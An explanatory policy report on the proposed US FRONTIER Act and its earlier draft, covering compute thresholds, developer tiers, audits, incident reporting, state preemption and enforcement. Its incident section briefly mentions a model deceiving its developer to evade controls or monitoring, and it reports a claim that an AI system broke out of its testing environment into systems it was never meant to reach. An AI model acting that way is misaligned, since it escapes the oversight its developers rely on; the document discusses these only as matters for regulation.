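Obernolte had supported the moratorium. A year later he reached a compromise with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wanted more oversight of AI. Under it, Congress would replace some state laws with federal rules. On June 4, 2026, they published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Franklin joined in releasing it, along with Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and two Democrats, Scott Peters of California and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia.

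The 269-page draft covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers of frontier models would have had to disclose information about those models, submit to outside audits and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. The draft would also have given CAISI, the federal testing body, a basis in law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

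In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. This would have blocked, for example, a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The timing was probably not a coincidence, as IAPP's *A view from DC* pointed out. Illinois legislators had just passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier developers, and President Trump signed an order on the security of the most powerful models in the same week.

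Franklin called the draft "an important step toward greater transparency and accountability for advanced AI systems" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). He wanted "clear rules of the road" that would encourage innovation and ensure responsible development. In 2024 he had not decided which guardrails he favored, so his support for mandatory disclosure and audits was a change. He did not mention preemption, although a patchwork of state laws had been one of his clearest worries in 2024. Houchin raised that concern in the same announcement.

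The House Democratic Commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper, and the Washington Examiner reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step."

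### Which developers the FRONTIER Act covers

The sponsors then reworked the part on frontier models and introduced it as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. Its full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Obernolte is the main sponsor, and Franklin is an original cosponsor with the other four members who had released the draft.

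The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about 290 days to reach the threshold. Renting them for that long at $2 per chip per hour would cost about $140 million.

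Every developer above the computing threshold has some duties, and those that earn and spend more have additional ones. Earnings and spending are measured over the previous 36 months and include those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Additional test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | All of the above; publish a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
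| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | All of the above; hire a government-licensed organization to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

A company would have to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor, even if its models were among the best in the world. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds as technology changes but could not lower them, which is a weakness if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

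### What they must publish, and who checks it

A developer would have to publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any risk assessments made under the developer's safety framework. The developer could black out trade secrets and security details if it explained why, but would have to send the government the full version.

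A large developer's safety framework is more general. It has to explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Companies would have at least a year to publish theirs.

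Each year, an auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. This audit alone would be a modest check, because a company could write a weak framework and follow it fully.

The second kind of review, for very large developers only, is meant to catch that problem. An independent verification organization licensed by the Under Secretary judges whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough. It reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. The company then has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the reviewers have seven more to give their opinion of the plan. Policy Gradients, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praised this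 arrangement because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

However, the reviewers apply a loose test. Precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so people who expect enormous benefits from AI could use it to justify a lot of risk. The reviewers also depend on the companies for their fees, as financial auditors do. The bill partly offsets this by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke a reviewing organization's license if it approves inadequate precautions. But the bill also protects licensed organizations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

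### Which incidents they must report

Developers would have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, or changes or steals them
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

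The last item does not cover deception that researchers deliberately provoke in a test. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

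A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it has occurred. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

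The bill does not define "loss of control." In the week it was introduced, according to Houchin, an advanced AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. That sounds like a loss of control, but without a definition, a company could argue that it was not if its staff stopped the model quickly. Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

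### State laws and enforcement

The bill would preempt state law more narrowly than the June draft. States could not impose new obligations on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, or incident reporting. They could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies' AI, and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. The main targets are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office. California's law on training data would probably survive, since it is not about catastrophic risk.

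In two other respects, the preemption is broad. The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date, whereas the June draft's would have ended after three years. It also applies to state rules for all AI developers, including those too small to have duties under the federal bill. A state could not require catastrophic-risk disclosures from a company just below the computing threshold, and the federal bill would not require them either.

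The U.S. Attorney General could sue developers for up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. State attorneys general who sign up to receive the reports could do the same, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put their suits on hold.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop or restrict work on a model or its use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones could bring up to ten years in prison. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give companies some protection from improvised orders, but it would also leave the decision to a single cabinet member.

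### A covered company and an exempt one

Suppose a company has earned $8 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development over the past 36 months, and is about to release a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The company belongs to the top tier and has all the duties in the table. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security staff find convincing evidence that someone has copied the model's weights. The company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell the Under Secretary. If it reports ten days late, the penalty could reach $10 million.

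Suppose a Lakeland startup uses 10<sup>22</sup> operations to train a model to find oranges among leaves. The startup is exempt because its training used one ten-thousandth of the threshold and the model does only one task. It would be exempt even if it had spent $2 billion, because the spending tests apply only to companies that have trained, or started training, a frontier model. It could also pay to use another company's frontier model without taking on any duties. Its position would be less clear if it downloaded and fine-tuned a frontier model, because the bill counts the original training together with later changes.

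### Franklin's reasons and the sponsors' replies

Franklin argues for the bill mostly by pointing to the companies it would leave alone. In *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*, from his office, he said that it focuses on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models," and that smaller innovators could build new technologies "instead of navigating unnecessary federal red tape." The argument holds for nearly all startups. But he also described the bill as tying coverage to research and development spending, which is not quite right. Computing power determines whether the bill covers a company, and spending helps determine how many duties the company has.

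Franklin's office said he had worked closely with Obernolte on the task force recommendations that informed the bill. That statement does not cover any role in drafting the bill, and both joint announcements present Obernolte and Trahan as the bill's leaders.

Franklin has said little about catastrophic risk. In his June and July statements, he mentioned neither that risk nor the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems, although both are central to the bill he cosponsored. The closest he has come is his 2024 prediction about when machines would decide to kill without a human involved. His cosponsors were much more direct in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). Obernolte said the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk, and Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire."

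The sponsors responded to critics of the June draft mainly by changing it. Peters said he had supported the first version so that they could develop a better one, and that advice from researchers and civil society had made this work. Some critics agreed that the new bill was better. Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI companies, had been concerned about the draft. In a statement that Capitol Releases republished, Purser called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser praised the narrower preemption and the auditing rules but still wanted improvements. Subramanyam conceded that the bill was "not perfect" but argued that Congress needed one that could pass.

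The revision did not resolve every concern. The FRONTIER Act omits the whistleblower protections in the June draft. Trahan and Peters told those who wanted states to keep their own frontier laws that developers should have a single national standard. That argument is stronger than it was for the 2025 moratorium because this bill would replace the state rules with federal ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends largely on how well the Commerce Department enforces the federal rules.

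### Money for CAISI

Franklin can influence AI policy more directly through his seat on the Appropriations Committee. In June 2026 he said he had begun "laying the groundwork" by "securing additional funding" for CAISI in the fiscal year 2027 spending bills. In July his office used the weaker phrase "supported increased funding." Neither statement includes a sum or a final outcome. The fiscal year did not begin until October, so in June "securing" most likely meant that the House committee's bill included the money, not that there was a final appropriation.

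The money would not automatically help to enforce the FRONTIER Act. The June draft had a section on CAISI, but the new bill does not mention CAISI and gives the work to the new Under Secretary. Its only fees would cover the cost of registering large developers. Congress would have to fund the rest separately, including the staff to license reviewers and read incident reports.

### Status of the bill

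On the day the FRONTIER Act was introduced, the House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which has the lead, and to the Science Committee for the parts within its jurisdiction. Franklin sits on the Science Committee but not on Energy and Commerce. Subramanyam pushed for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the July referral as of September 9. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). It is now December 2026, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it lapses, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
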